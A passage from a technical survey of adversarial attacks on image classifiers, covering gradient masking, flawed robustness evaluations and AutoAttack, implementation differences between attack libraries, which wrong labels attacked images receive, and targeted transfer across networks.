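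Success rates also depend on the source of the similarity ranking. Averaged over all attacks and networks, success on distant targets was 44% with WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, and 39% with CLIP. WordNet gives many unrelated classes the same similarity score, so which one counts as most distant is partly arbitrary.

### Confidence, rounding and the output layer

An experimenter can require the target class to win by a minimum lead, which Carlini and Wagner set with the parameter κ. In the two-input classifier with logits A = 2, B = x₁ + 4x₂ and C = 2x₁ + x₂, giving C a lead of κ requires an L-infinity budget of (6 + 4κ)/7, which is 0.857 for a tie, 0.914 for a lead of 0.1 and 1.143 for a lead of 0.5. With a budget of 0.9, the same attack therefore succeeds if any lead is enough but fails if the lead must be at least 0.1.

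Carlini and Wagner raised κ above zero to make examples that would also work on a second network. They tested this with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of examples that worked on both rose steadily until κ reached about 20, then stayed near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, reaching that level required a κ of 40.

Rounding can also turn a success into a failure. Suppose the two-input classifier accepts only multiples of 0.05, and an attack returns (0.86, 0.285), where C leads by 0.005. Rounding gives (0.85, 0.30), where the logits are 2 for A, 2.05 for B and 2 for C, so the label is B instead of the target, C. Moving each input by one level, to (0.90, 0.25), restores C with a lead of 0.05, but the largest change is then 0.90, up from 0.86 before rounding.

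Carlini and Wagner rounded pixel values to whole levels before counting successes, a step they say most earlier work ignored. Rounding can move a value by up to half a level. This rarely matters for a fast gradient attack with a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels, but it can matter for their ImageNet attack, where the largest change to any value averaged 1.5 levels for a random target.

All these tests assume that the output layer has one logit per class. A network can instead use fewer outputs than classes by giving each class a string of plus and minus signs. A class's score is the sum of the outputs, each multiplied by the corresponding sign in the class's string, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. For example, three outputs can represent four classes with the strings +++ for A, +−− for B, −+− for C and −−+ for D. Lowering the first output raises the scores of C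 and D equally, so an attack targeting C must also push the second output above the third. The margin loss still works if the attack computes it from the class scores, but an attack that treats each output as the logit of one class optimises the wrong quantity.

### How a defence can hide its adversarial examples

Some defences lower an attack's success rate through gradient masking: the classifier's gradients become useless to the attack, but the adversarial examples remain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that necessarily cause masking, and distinguishes three types:

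- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong, because the defence adds a step without a usable slope or causes numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one calculation to the next, because the defence randomly alters the picture or the network.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients become far too large or too small, often because the defence runs a network several times and feeds each output into the next run.

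Defensive distillation masks gradients by making the logits very large. It trains two networks, dividing the logits of each by a constant T before the softmax, and removes the division once the second network is in use. During training, the second network learns to produce logits about T times larger to offset the division. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without distillation. When the logits are this large, an attack that computes gradients from the probabilities usually gets zero.

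The original paper on defensive distillation reported that attack success on MNIST fell from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Using their own L2 attack, Carlini and Wagner found no relation between T and the average distance to an adversarial example (correlation −0.05). Raising T made the older attacks fail more often without moving adversarial examples farther from the original images.

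They conclude that distillation added almost no value, which is fair for MNIST, where the average L2 distance for a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, so distillation forced the attack to make larger changes there, though they were still small. They also observed, without an explanation, that the fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks when the logits were divided by T again, which solves the vanishing gradient problem.

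### Defences that failed a second test

Distillation was one of many defences whose first tests were too weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were claimed, without proof, to be secure against white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients.

A group led by Carlini published guidelines for testing defences in 2019. Pintor and colleagues report that a 2020 re-test by Tramèr and others still found overestimated robustness in 13 defences published after the guidelines.

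Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took a different approach and removed the need to tune an attack for each defence. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a success if any of them finds a wrong label:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best picture so far.
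2. Auto-PGD with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, run towards nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, run towards the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's scores but no gradients.

The scale-free loss divides one difference of logits by another. In its targeted form, the numerator is the target's logit minus the true class's logit, so the loss can be positive even when a third class has a higher logit than both. At (0.9, 0.9) in the two-input classifier, the logit of the target, C, exceeds that of the true class, A, by 0.7, but the classifier outputs B. AutoAttack would count that as a success, so this targeted attack, like FAB's, can succeed without producing the target class.

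Aiming at several classes in turn still helps an attack find wrong labels. On CIFAR and ImageNet networks, it made Auto-PGD with the scale-free loss more effective in 35 of 36 cases, and for one CIFAR-10 network it cut the share of pictures still labelled correctly from 48.4% to 35.9%. The attack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits for the original picture, so the test does not measure how easily an attack can reach an unlikely class.

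Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The largest gap was on MNIST, where the reported accuracy was 64.25% and AutoAttack reduced it to zero. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from a test that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of PGD.

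The published robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which was trained on PGD attacks, was only slightly too high, at 47.0% rather than 44.0%. Defences that had seemed much better often turned out to be worse.

Testing with a single attack can be misleading. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.5% of the pictures correctly labelled, while the scale-free version left none. On another, FAB changed no correct labels, but Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. On some networks, even the most reliable of the four attacks left accuracy up to 12 percentage points higher than the best attack did.

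The gradients of randomised defences change from one calculation to the next, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each Auto-PGD step. Robust accuracy was below the reported value in all nine tests, and more than 10 points below it in seven.

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard then covered more than 120 defences and gave both the AutoAttack result and the best known accuracy estimate for each. RobustBench also flags a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack does better than the gradient-based attacks, since an attack with gradients should normally be stronger.

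These results are all untargeted, but they also limit how often the same attacks could produce a chosen wrong class, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. AutoAttack changed correct labels to wrong ones on 43% of the test pictures for Mądry and colleagues' network, so its four attacks cannot have changed correct labels to any particular wrong one on more than 43%, although a stronger attack might.

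### Finding out why an attack failed

Pintor and colleagues divided attack failures into six kinds and wrote an automatic check for each:

- The gradient is missing or zero. The check looks for a zero gradient or an error. The repair is to treat the faulty component as if it passed its input through unchanged when computing the gradient.
- The loss is too noisy. The check draws 100 points within a distance of 0.001 of the picture and measures whether the loss varies by 10% or more on average. Averaging the loss over many random changes gives the attack a usable direction.
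- The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later picture that is not one. The repair is to keep the best picture.
- The attack stops too early. The check measures whether the loss was still improving noticeably over the last ten steps. More steps or a different step size can help.
- The attack runs on a simplified copy of the defended classifier. The check looks for examples that fool the copy but not the real one, and the repair is to include every part of the defence in the attack.
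- The attack fails even with no distance limit. It must be stuck, because adversarial examples certainly exist, and it probably needs a different loss.

The third failure is a simple programming mistake, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Against one defence, it hid successful attacks on 33% of the pictures.

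They then repeated the original tests of seven defences, most of which they already knew to be flawed, on 100 pictures each. The table gives the share of pictures still labelled correctly.

| Defence | Original test | Auto-PGD, better of two losses | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| Noisy activation function (k-winners-take-all) | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random changes to the picture | 32% | 12% | 0% |
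| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Extra class for suspicious pictures | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Auto-PGD was enough against four of the seven defences. It did poorly against the noisy and random defences because it did not average the loss. It could not compute gradients through JPEG compression, so Pintor and colleagues ran it on the undefended network and tested the resulting images on the defended one. The choice of loss could also make a large difference. Against the detector, accuracy was 3% when the attack used cross-entropy and 68% when it used the scale-free loss.

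Pintor and colleagues also checked six newer defences, most of them from RobustBench. With the distance limit removed, Auto-PGD still failed on two to ten of the ten pictures they tried for each network. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. The check shows that the search can get stuck on these networks, but not that any picture counted as robust has an adversarial example within the budget of 8/255.

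Passing the checks proves nothing either, because they would miss an unknown kind of failure, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection to an older list of five warning signs. Researchers had begun to treat the absence of those signs as proof that a defence did not rely on obfuscated gradients, but some defences that add random noise to the network obfuscate gradients without showing the signs.

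### One attack, many implementations

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. It counted any wrong label as a success. Each implementation was limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per picture, and otherwise kept its default settings in most cases.

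They scored each implementation by comparing its distances with the smallest distance that any attack in the test found for each picture. A score of 100% means the implementation matched the best result every time, and zero means it found nothing within the range of budgets that the best results cover. Suppose the best distances for two pictures are 1 and 2. An attack that needs 1.5 and 2 scores only 50%, although its average distance is just 17% larger. Because the best results come only from the attacks in the test, even a perfect score doesn't mean an attack found the true minimum distortion.

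For Auto-PGD under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 91% and the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. Extra starts usually make an attack stronger, but here they weakened it by using up the allowed passes before it could try smaller budgets.

On ImageNet, the original code was weaker than the version in another library, AdvLib. It scored 36% under L2 and 39% under L-infinity, compared with 96% and 97% for AdvLib's version, which used the scale-free loss instead of cross-entropy. Across all the tests, none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all high-scoring attacks rescaled the gradient so that its magnitude did not determine the step size.

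Some implementations failed on some pictures even with no limit on how much they could change them. On the CIFAR-10 networks, Foolbox's version of DeepFool under L2 found a wrong label for 98.6% of the pictures, while ART's version did so for 84.9%. Other implementations, such as DeepFool in TorchAttacks, could stop with an error partway through a batch of pictures. The weakest implementation of the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack reached 86.2%, with any wrong class counted as a success. Carlini and Wagner had reported 100% for chosen classes, but they used a much longer search and attacked undefended and distilled networks. Four of the five CIFAR-10 networks in AttackBench had other defences.

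## Which wrong classes adversarial images end up in

Filus and Cruz-Duarte aimed a fast gradient attack at distant ImageNet classes. It changed about 90% of labels, but almost never to the target class. When an attack produces an unintended label, it is often one that already scored highly on the unaltered image, usually because it names something similar. Some attacks instead send many different images to the same few labels.

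### Mistakes that need no attacker

ImageNet's labels overlap, so a classifier can give a reasonable answer that counts as wrong. In *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) note that "screen" and "television" can mean the same thing, and they count 130 dog labels among the thousand, including wild relatives such as wolves and foxes.

In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make 160 plain pictures of each of ten kinds of animal, then had a network trained on ImageNet classify them. The network mislabelled 4.1% of the pictures on average, but 29.2% of the dogs and none of the sheep. They suspect that uneven training data is the cause, since ImageNet has 118 categories for domestic dogs and one for horses. Further training on a more balanced set of ten animals cut the average error rate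 to 1.0%.

The setting made a bigger difference. When Zhu and colleagues added random words for weather, pose, background and viewpoint to their requests, the original network mislabelled 36.5% of the pictures. Searching for the most harmful wordings raised that to 84.7%. Words such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" often led to errors. Some of these errors may come from the generator, because a picture of a cat in thick fog may not show much of the cat. But the researchers report the same weaknesses with real photographs.

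A network can also confuse unrelated classes that share a background or surface pattern. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) describes a network that confused yurts with alps, apparently because both appear against sky and open landscape. It also confused brain coral with jackfruit, which both have a knobbly surface. An attack caused the coral mistake, but the wrong label already ranked second for the unaltered picture.

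Many photographs show several things at once, and an attack can exploit that. In an example from *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), an attack changed a network's label from "jeep" to "ambulance" by giving more weight to regions such as a red cross. Five people judged whether the network's label fit each altered picture. The error rate fell from 92.04% to 76.78% when the labels they accepted no longer counted as errors, so they accepted about one in six of the original errors.

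Saving an image as a compressed JPEG file can change the label a classifier gives it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that an Inception v3 network was 57% accurate on ImageNet pictures with heavy random noise, but only 10% accurate on a public copy of the same noisy pictures stored as compressed JPEGs. The network labelled one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% afterwards.

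### From errors in noise to nearby adversarial examples

The same paper uses errors in random noise to predict how close adversarial examples should be. Suppose we add noise to a picture many times and the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies. If its decision boundary is flat, the L2 distance from the original picture to the nearest error is

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture lies 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. Random noise spreads its length over 3,072 directions, of which only one leads straight to the boundary, while an attack can put its whole change into that one.

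Networks don't have flat boundaries, so the researchers checked the prediction. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which 1% of the noisy copies got a wrong label, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. On most pictures, from both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the relation between the noise level and the distance to the error was close to that for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

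In one of their examples, a photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and a targeted PGD attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a much closer error, labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur), at 0.024. We therefore can't infer much about the distance to one wrong class from the distance to another.

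The paper also has a theorem, which does not assume a flat boundary, that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The researchers apply it to all wrong labels together, but the underlying inequality holds for any set of pictures, including the decision region of a single class. So if 0.1% of the panda's noisy copies are classified as poodles, at least half of the copies are within about 0.25 of the poodle region, although a typical copy is 31.4 from the original photograph.

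That is a guarantee about a chosen class, but it covers only noisy copies of the photograph, not the clean original. It is also useless for any class that the classifier never assigns to a noisy copy, which is probably true of most of ImageNet's thousand classes on any one picture.

Resistance to small changes only partly overlaps with resistance to everyday damage such as noise. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one but did no better on noisy digits. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped against noise and blur but cut accuracy on pictures with severely reduced contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

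### Patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a change that looks like static can make a classifier answer "cat" because it contains real evidence for "cat" in a form people can't see. Noise rates help predict how far away an error is, but they don't explain why the image ends up in that particular class.

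They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker changes each picture, within the budget, to make y·f as low as possible.

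A feature that passes only the first test is useful but non-robust. For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first equals y in 90% of cases and −y in the rest, so its usefulness is 0.8. The second always equals 0.01·y, so its usefulness is 1 after scaling. If an attacker can change each number by 0.02, the worst-case usefulness is 0.78 for the first and −1 for the second. Training only for accuracy favors the second number, which always matches y in sign, but an attacker can reverse that sign with a tiny change.

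To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost nothing else could help:

1. Choose a target class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule based on its true class.
2. Run a targeted attack with a small budget so that an ordinary network outputs the target.
3. Relabel the altered picture as the target class, so that a picture of a dog may now have the label "cat".
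4. Train a new network on these pairs, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is in the last row, which used a fixed rule. What a person sees in those training pictures always indicates the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would do worse than chance. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The perturbations towards "cat" must therefore share something with unaltered photographs of cats.

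Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary pictures. They also cite Gabriel Goh's finding that, when targets are random, a small part of the accuracy comes from visible features that the attack also shifts. Goh's objection applies less to the fixed-rule result, because relying on visible features there would lead the network to misclassify ordinary pictures.

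In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether these features are generally useful. They used features from networks trained with labels to build training pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, then trained new networks on them in several ways. The table gives each method's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet as a share of its accuracy when trained on ordinary pictures. Contrastive learning trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. Neither uses labels until a simple classifier is added at the end.

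| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Contrastive learning | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Diffusion model | 86.1% | 14.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of training, which is a good reason not to call them properties of the objects in the images. But the classifiers people usually attack are trained with labels, and for those classifiers the shortcuts do predict the class. Non-robust features therefore still mostly explain which wrong labels adversarial images get.

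Some evidence also suggests that non-robust features reflect how classes relate to each other. In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups, and looked only at the mistakes. An ordinary network's wrong labels were closer in meaning to the true ones than those of an adversarially trained network, even under fairly strong attack. Abreu and colleagues had expected the opposite, since adversarial training should leave a network with the features that people can see. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks make their mistakes on different pictures, but it suggests that non-robust features, which people can't see, help keep wrong labels close in meaning to the true ones.

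### Where transferred attacks land

The largest count of wrong classes comes from Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They used seven networks: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers. From ImageNet's validation set they kept the 19,025 pictures that all seven labelled correctly. They attacked one network with a chosen target class, using PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack, and tested the resulting images on the others. They define an untargeted transfer as an unintended misclassification, in which the second network's label is neither the correct class nor the target.

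The attacks produced 289,244 examples that fooled another network, 173,549 with PGD and 115,695 with the Carlini-Wagner attack. In 71.1% of cases, the new label was among the five classes that ranked highest for the clean picture. In 59.6% it was among the top three. (The paper's text also gives a count of 215,717 for the top five, which would be 74.6%, but the detailed tables support the lower figure.)

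These shares are well above chance. The classifier ranks the correct class first on the clean image, so the top five contain only four of the 999 wrong labels. If every wrong label were equally likely, those four would receive 0.4% of the examples. The share also varied little between attacks, at 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini-Wagner.

Ozbulak and colleagues then used WordNet, whose hierarchy organises ImageNet's classes, to check how often an image's new class was in the same broader group as its original one. We added the last column, which shows the share expected if all 999 wrong labels were equally likely.

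| Group | Classes in the group | New label in the same group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Arachnids | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| Garments | 24 | 23.4% | 2.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Canines have the highest share of adversarial images that stay within their group, partly because the group contains so many classes. Relative to chance, feline and arachnid images stay within their groups far more strongly than canine images do. Images of mechanisms barely do so, probably because WordNet groups words by meaning and two mechanisms need not look alike.

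Dogs make up 13% of the source images but 18% of the successful adversarial examples. Nearly one in six of all successes in the study was an image of a canine classified as a different canine. An attack's success rate on ImageNet therefore depends partly on how many of the test images show dogs.

Two choices in the set-up may affect these figures. Ozbulak and colleagues used a PGD budget of 38/255, about 15% of the range of each pixel value, to get many examples that transfer. This is a large budget for ImageNet. Their attacks also stopped once a picture became adversarial, which favours whichever wrong class the picture reaches first. An attack that continued towards its target might leave fewer pictures among the near neighbours. The networks date from 2021 or earlier, but in Filus and Cruz-Duarte's 2025 tests, the weaker attacks also reached similar classes far more often than distant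 ones.

### How far an attack pushes the original label down

Attacks also differ in how far they push the original label down the classifier's ranking. The usual success rate, which Mopuri and colleagues call the fooling rate, measures only how often the top label changes. They extend it to a "fooling rate at rank K", the share of images whose original label is no longer among the K highest-scoring labels after the attack. If an attack moves "cat" from first place to third, it succeeds at K = 1 and K = 2 but fails at K = 3.

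Mopuri and colleagues ran seven attacks on four ImageNet networks, using 10,000 pictures that the networks labelled correctly. DeepFool almost always just swapped the top two labels and never pushed the original label below third place, while PGD pushed it much further down. To compare the attacks, they counted an attack as successful at K if it pushed the original label out of the top K. They then measured the area under the curve of success rates for K up to 100, where a higher value means that the original label fell further. DeepFool scored 0.02 on every network, and PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83.

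The attacks' designs explain most of this gap. DeepFool stops just past the nearest boundary, where the original class still scores almost as high as the new one, while untargeted PGD continues after the label has changed. The Carlini-Wagner attack also scored 0.02, but Mopuri and colleagues used a version that keeps changes small and behaves like an attack on the easiest class, so the score is weak evidence of how the attack performs with a fixed target.

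The original label can rank low even when the new label is close to it in meaning. A classifier could rank the correct label for a photograph of a terrier below 50 others and still label the photograph as some kind of dog. Mopuri and colleagues therefore added two measures of the distance between the original and new labels.

Their semantic measure uses Wu-Palmer similarity, which depends on how deep in WordNet the closest shared category of two words lies:

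similarity = 2 × depth of shared category / (depth of first word + depth of second word)

If two breeds are at depth 10 and share a category at depth 9, their similarity is 0.9. If a breed and a vehicle at the same depth share only a category at depth 3, their similarity is 0.3. A changed label counts as a success only if the similarity between the old and new labels is below a threshold, which Mopuri and colleagues set at 0.7 because about 95% of ImageNet's label pairs fall below it.

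The visual measure compares classes as the network represents them. Each class has a list of weights in the last layer, and the similarity of two classes is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The threshold is 0.1, which is again higher than the similarity of about 95% of pairs. The two measures can disagree. Brain coral and jackfruit have a semantic similarity of only 0.46, but their visual similarity is 0.23, which is above the visual threshold. Confusing them therefore counts as a serious error on the semantic measure but not on the visual one.

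The choice of measure can also change which network looks most robust. ResNet-152 had the least semantic confusion of the four networks but the most visual confusion. The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks did the least semantic damage. An iterative attack aimed at the least likely class was the most damaging of those that compute a separate change for each image.

### Why one change for every picture favours a few labels

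Universal perturbations did more semantic damage overall than the other attacks. A universal perturbation is a change that an attacker computes once and adds to every picture. Mopuri and colleagues added one to all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, and GoogLeNet then assigned them to only 17% of the thousand classes. Researchers call the labels given to the most pictures dominant labels.

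The two-input classifier with logits A = 2, B = x₁ + 4x₂ and C = 2x₁ + x₂ shows how this can happen. Adding 0.5 to both x₁ and x₂ always raises B by 2.5 and C by 1.5 and leaves A unchanged, so any input whose label changes ends up in B. An attack that computes a new change for each input can instead send one input to B and another to C.

A network isn't linear, so the shift in each logit varies from picture to picture, and there can be more than one dominant label. But a universal attack that accepts any wrong label can still be expected to find a direction that raises the logits of a few classes relative to nearly all the others. Mopuri and colleagues repeat another hypothesis, that dominant labels occupy especially large regions of the space of pictures. Large regions could make those labels easier to reach, but the example shows that a label can dominate without one.

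Attacks that treat each picture separately can also narrow the range of labels. Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, attacked 400 ImageNet pictures with 310 different target labels and submitted the attacked versions to two Google Cloud Vision services. The object detection service gave 161 different labels for the clean pictures and between 82 and 98 for the attacked ones, depending on the attack. For the label detection service, the number fell from 1,162 to between 730 and 1,008.

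Object detection also found people less often and animals more often, while label detection began to return labels such as "art", "painting", "plant" and "grass". Zhao and colleagues suggest that the perturbation resembles some of these things. They also suggest that Google's system may fall back on certain labels when it is unsure, though nobody outside the company can easily check this.

*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) studies attacks that add a written word to a photograph to mislead the image-and-text model CLIP. The word usually shifted the model's prediction towards the word's meaning, but in a "non-negligible number of cases" the model chose a class that matched neither the picture nor the word.

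### Whether a near miss should count

If so many attacked images of dogs are classified as other kinds of dog, success rates that count every changed label may exaggerate the harm. Zhao and colleagues propose counting only semantic mismatches, so an attack on a picture of a mug would count as a success if the classifier outputs "turnip" but not if it outputs "cup".

They also give a practical reason. Google doesn't publish the full list of labels its service can return, so an outsider can't know whether "basenji" is one of them. If the service returns "dog" for a basenji, an exact comparison would count a correct answer as a successful attack.

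In their own test, one person looked at up to ten labels for each picture and counted an untargeted attack as successful if none of them was related to the true label. By that rule, 31.5% of the clean pictures already failed in object detection and 9.75% in label detection. The strongest attack raised these figures to 62.5% and 35%. The attack caused only the new failures, which make up at least 31% of all pictures in object detection and about 25% in label detection.

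Zhao and colleagues admit that relatedness depends on what matters in the picture. For example, their judge had to decide whether "tableware" fairly describes a cup of espresso, which it does only if the cup matters rather than the coffee. The right rule also depends on the user. Someone who alters a photograph to hide that it shows the inside of their home gains nothing if the label changes from "bedroom" to "living room".

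Shamsabadi and colleagues avoid case-by-case judgements by sorting ImageNet's labels into 11 fixed groups, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and devices, and designing an attack that tries to move the predicted label out of the original group. This method is easy to repeat, but the groups are coarse. The devices group contains 172 labels, and confusing any two of them would count as harmless.

The strongest objection to these proposals is that similar things can call for very different actions. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* therefore counts every misclassification, and gives the example of one road sign recognised as another. Two road signs are close in meaning, so a semantic rule could discount a mistake that causes a crash. Mopuri and colleagues, who designed their measures to capture severity, also accept that all label changes should count equally when measuring robustness.

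The reply is convincing for classifiers whose labels are distinct. If a tiny change to an image can switch the predicted breed, the classifier is unstable, and whether this matters depends on how the prediction is used, which WordNet does not record. Synonyms are an exception, because a change from "screen" to "television" may not be a mistake. Pictures that show objects from both the old class and the new one are another exception.

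A semantic rule would also change what success means for targeted attacks. Mopuri and colleagues suggest counting a targeted attack as successful if the new label is similar enough to the target. An attack aimed at one breed of dog would then count as successful if the classifier reported another breed. This rule would suit an attacker who only needs the classifier to report some kind of dog, but it would no longer test whether the attack can produce its exact target class.

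## Transferred attacks, photographed objects and commercial services

A victim network often mislabels an adversarial image that an attacker computed on a surrogate network, but much less often gives it the attacker's target label. Printing the image, photographing it or sending it to a commercial service adds steps that the attacker does not control.

### Why the target gets lost

In this example, the surrogate is the two-input classifier with logits A = 2, B = x₁ + 4x₂ and C = 2x₁ + x₂. The victim differs in only one coefficient, with B = 1.2x₁ + 4x₂. With target C and a budget of 0.9, the margin-loss attack on the surrogate returns (0.9, 0.275). The victim's logits there are 2 for A, 2.18 for B and 2.075 for C, so it misclassifies the input as B, not as the target C. An untargeted attack that ends at (0.9, 0.9) transfers easily, because B has the largest logit by a wide margin in both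 classifiers.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured this gap on five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 pictures that all five networks labelled correctly, and for each picture they chose by hand a target class far in meaning from the true one. Targeted attacks always produced the target class on the network they were computed on, but did so on the other networks for 0% to 4% of the pictures. Untargeted attacks of similar size caused the other networks to misclassify 61% to 95% of the pictures.

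Larger changes to the image did not make targeted attacks transfer reliably. Even when Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target was among the victim model's five highest-ranked labels, the best success rate was 10%.

To see why, they mapped the labels on a flat slice through the space of images, starting from one photograph of an anemone fish. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient and the other a random direction. The boundary of the region with the correct label was in nearly the same place for all five networks. Just beyond it, along the gradient, the three ResNets gave the same wrong label, "orange". Farther out, the five maps differed, even among the ResNets. An attack that only has to leave the correct region can use the boundary that the networks have in common, but one aimed at a distant label has to reach a part of the slice where their maps differ.

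Each slice contained 9 to 21 of the thousand labels. This helps explain why single-step attacks, which search along one line, seldom reach a chosen class even on the surrogate. But the maps show only one photograph and two directions out of more than a hundred thousand, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it.

### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues then computed each attack to raise the target's average probability across four networks, and tested the result on the fifth. Similarly, in the two-input example, an attack that minimises the average margin loss of both classifiers ends at (0.9, 0.23), where C leads by 0.03 in both.

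The table compares the four-network attack with the best result from any single surrogate.

| Victim | Misled: single surrogate | Misled: four surrogates | Target reached: single surrogate | Target reached: four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

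The targeted attack succeeded most often against the ResNets, probably because the surrogates always included two other ResNets. It succeeded much less often against VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no surrogates from their own architecture families.

These attacks also changed the pictures a lot. The root-mean-square change was about 30 on the scale from 0 to 255 for the targeted four-network attack and about 17 for the untargeted one. Most later studies allow no pixel value to change by more than 16, which would rule out both attacks.

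An attack that uses several surrogates can fail to produce the target class even on those surrogates, where success rates ranged from 63% to 99%. The attack optimises an average, which can be high even when one network gives the target a low probability. If three networks give the target a probability of 0.95 and the fourth gives it 0.02, the average is still 0.72.

### How more steps and another loss changed the picture

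Researchers long considered targeted transfer extremely difficult, and some trained extra models for every target class to achieve it. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that much of the difficulty came from stopping the attack too early. Untargeted attacks converge within a few steps, so most experimenters had also stopped targeted attacks after 20 steps or fewer.

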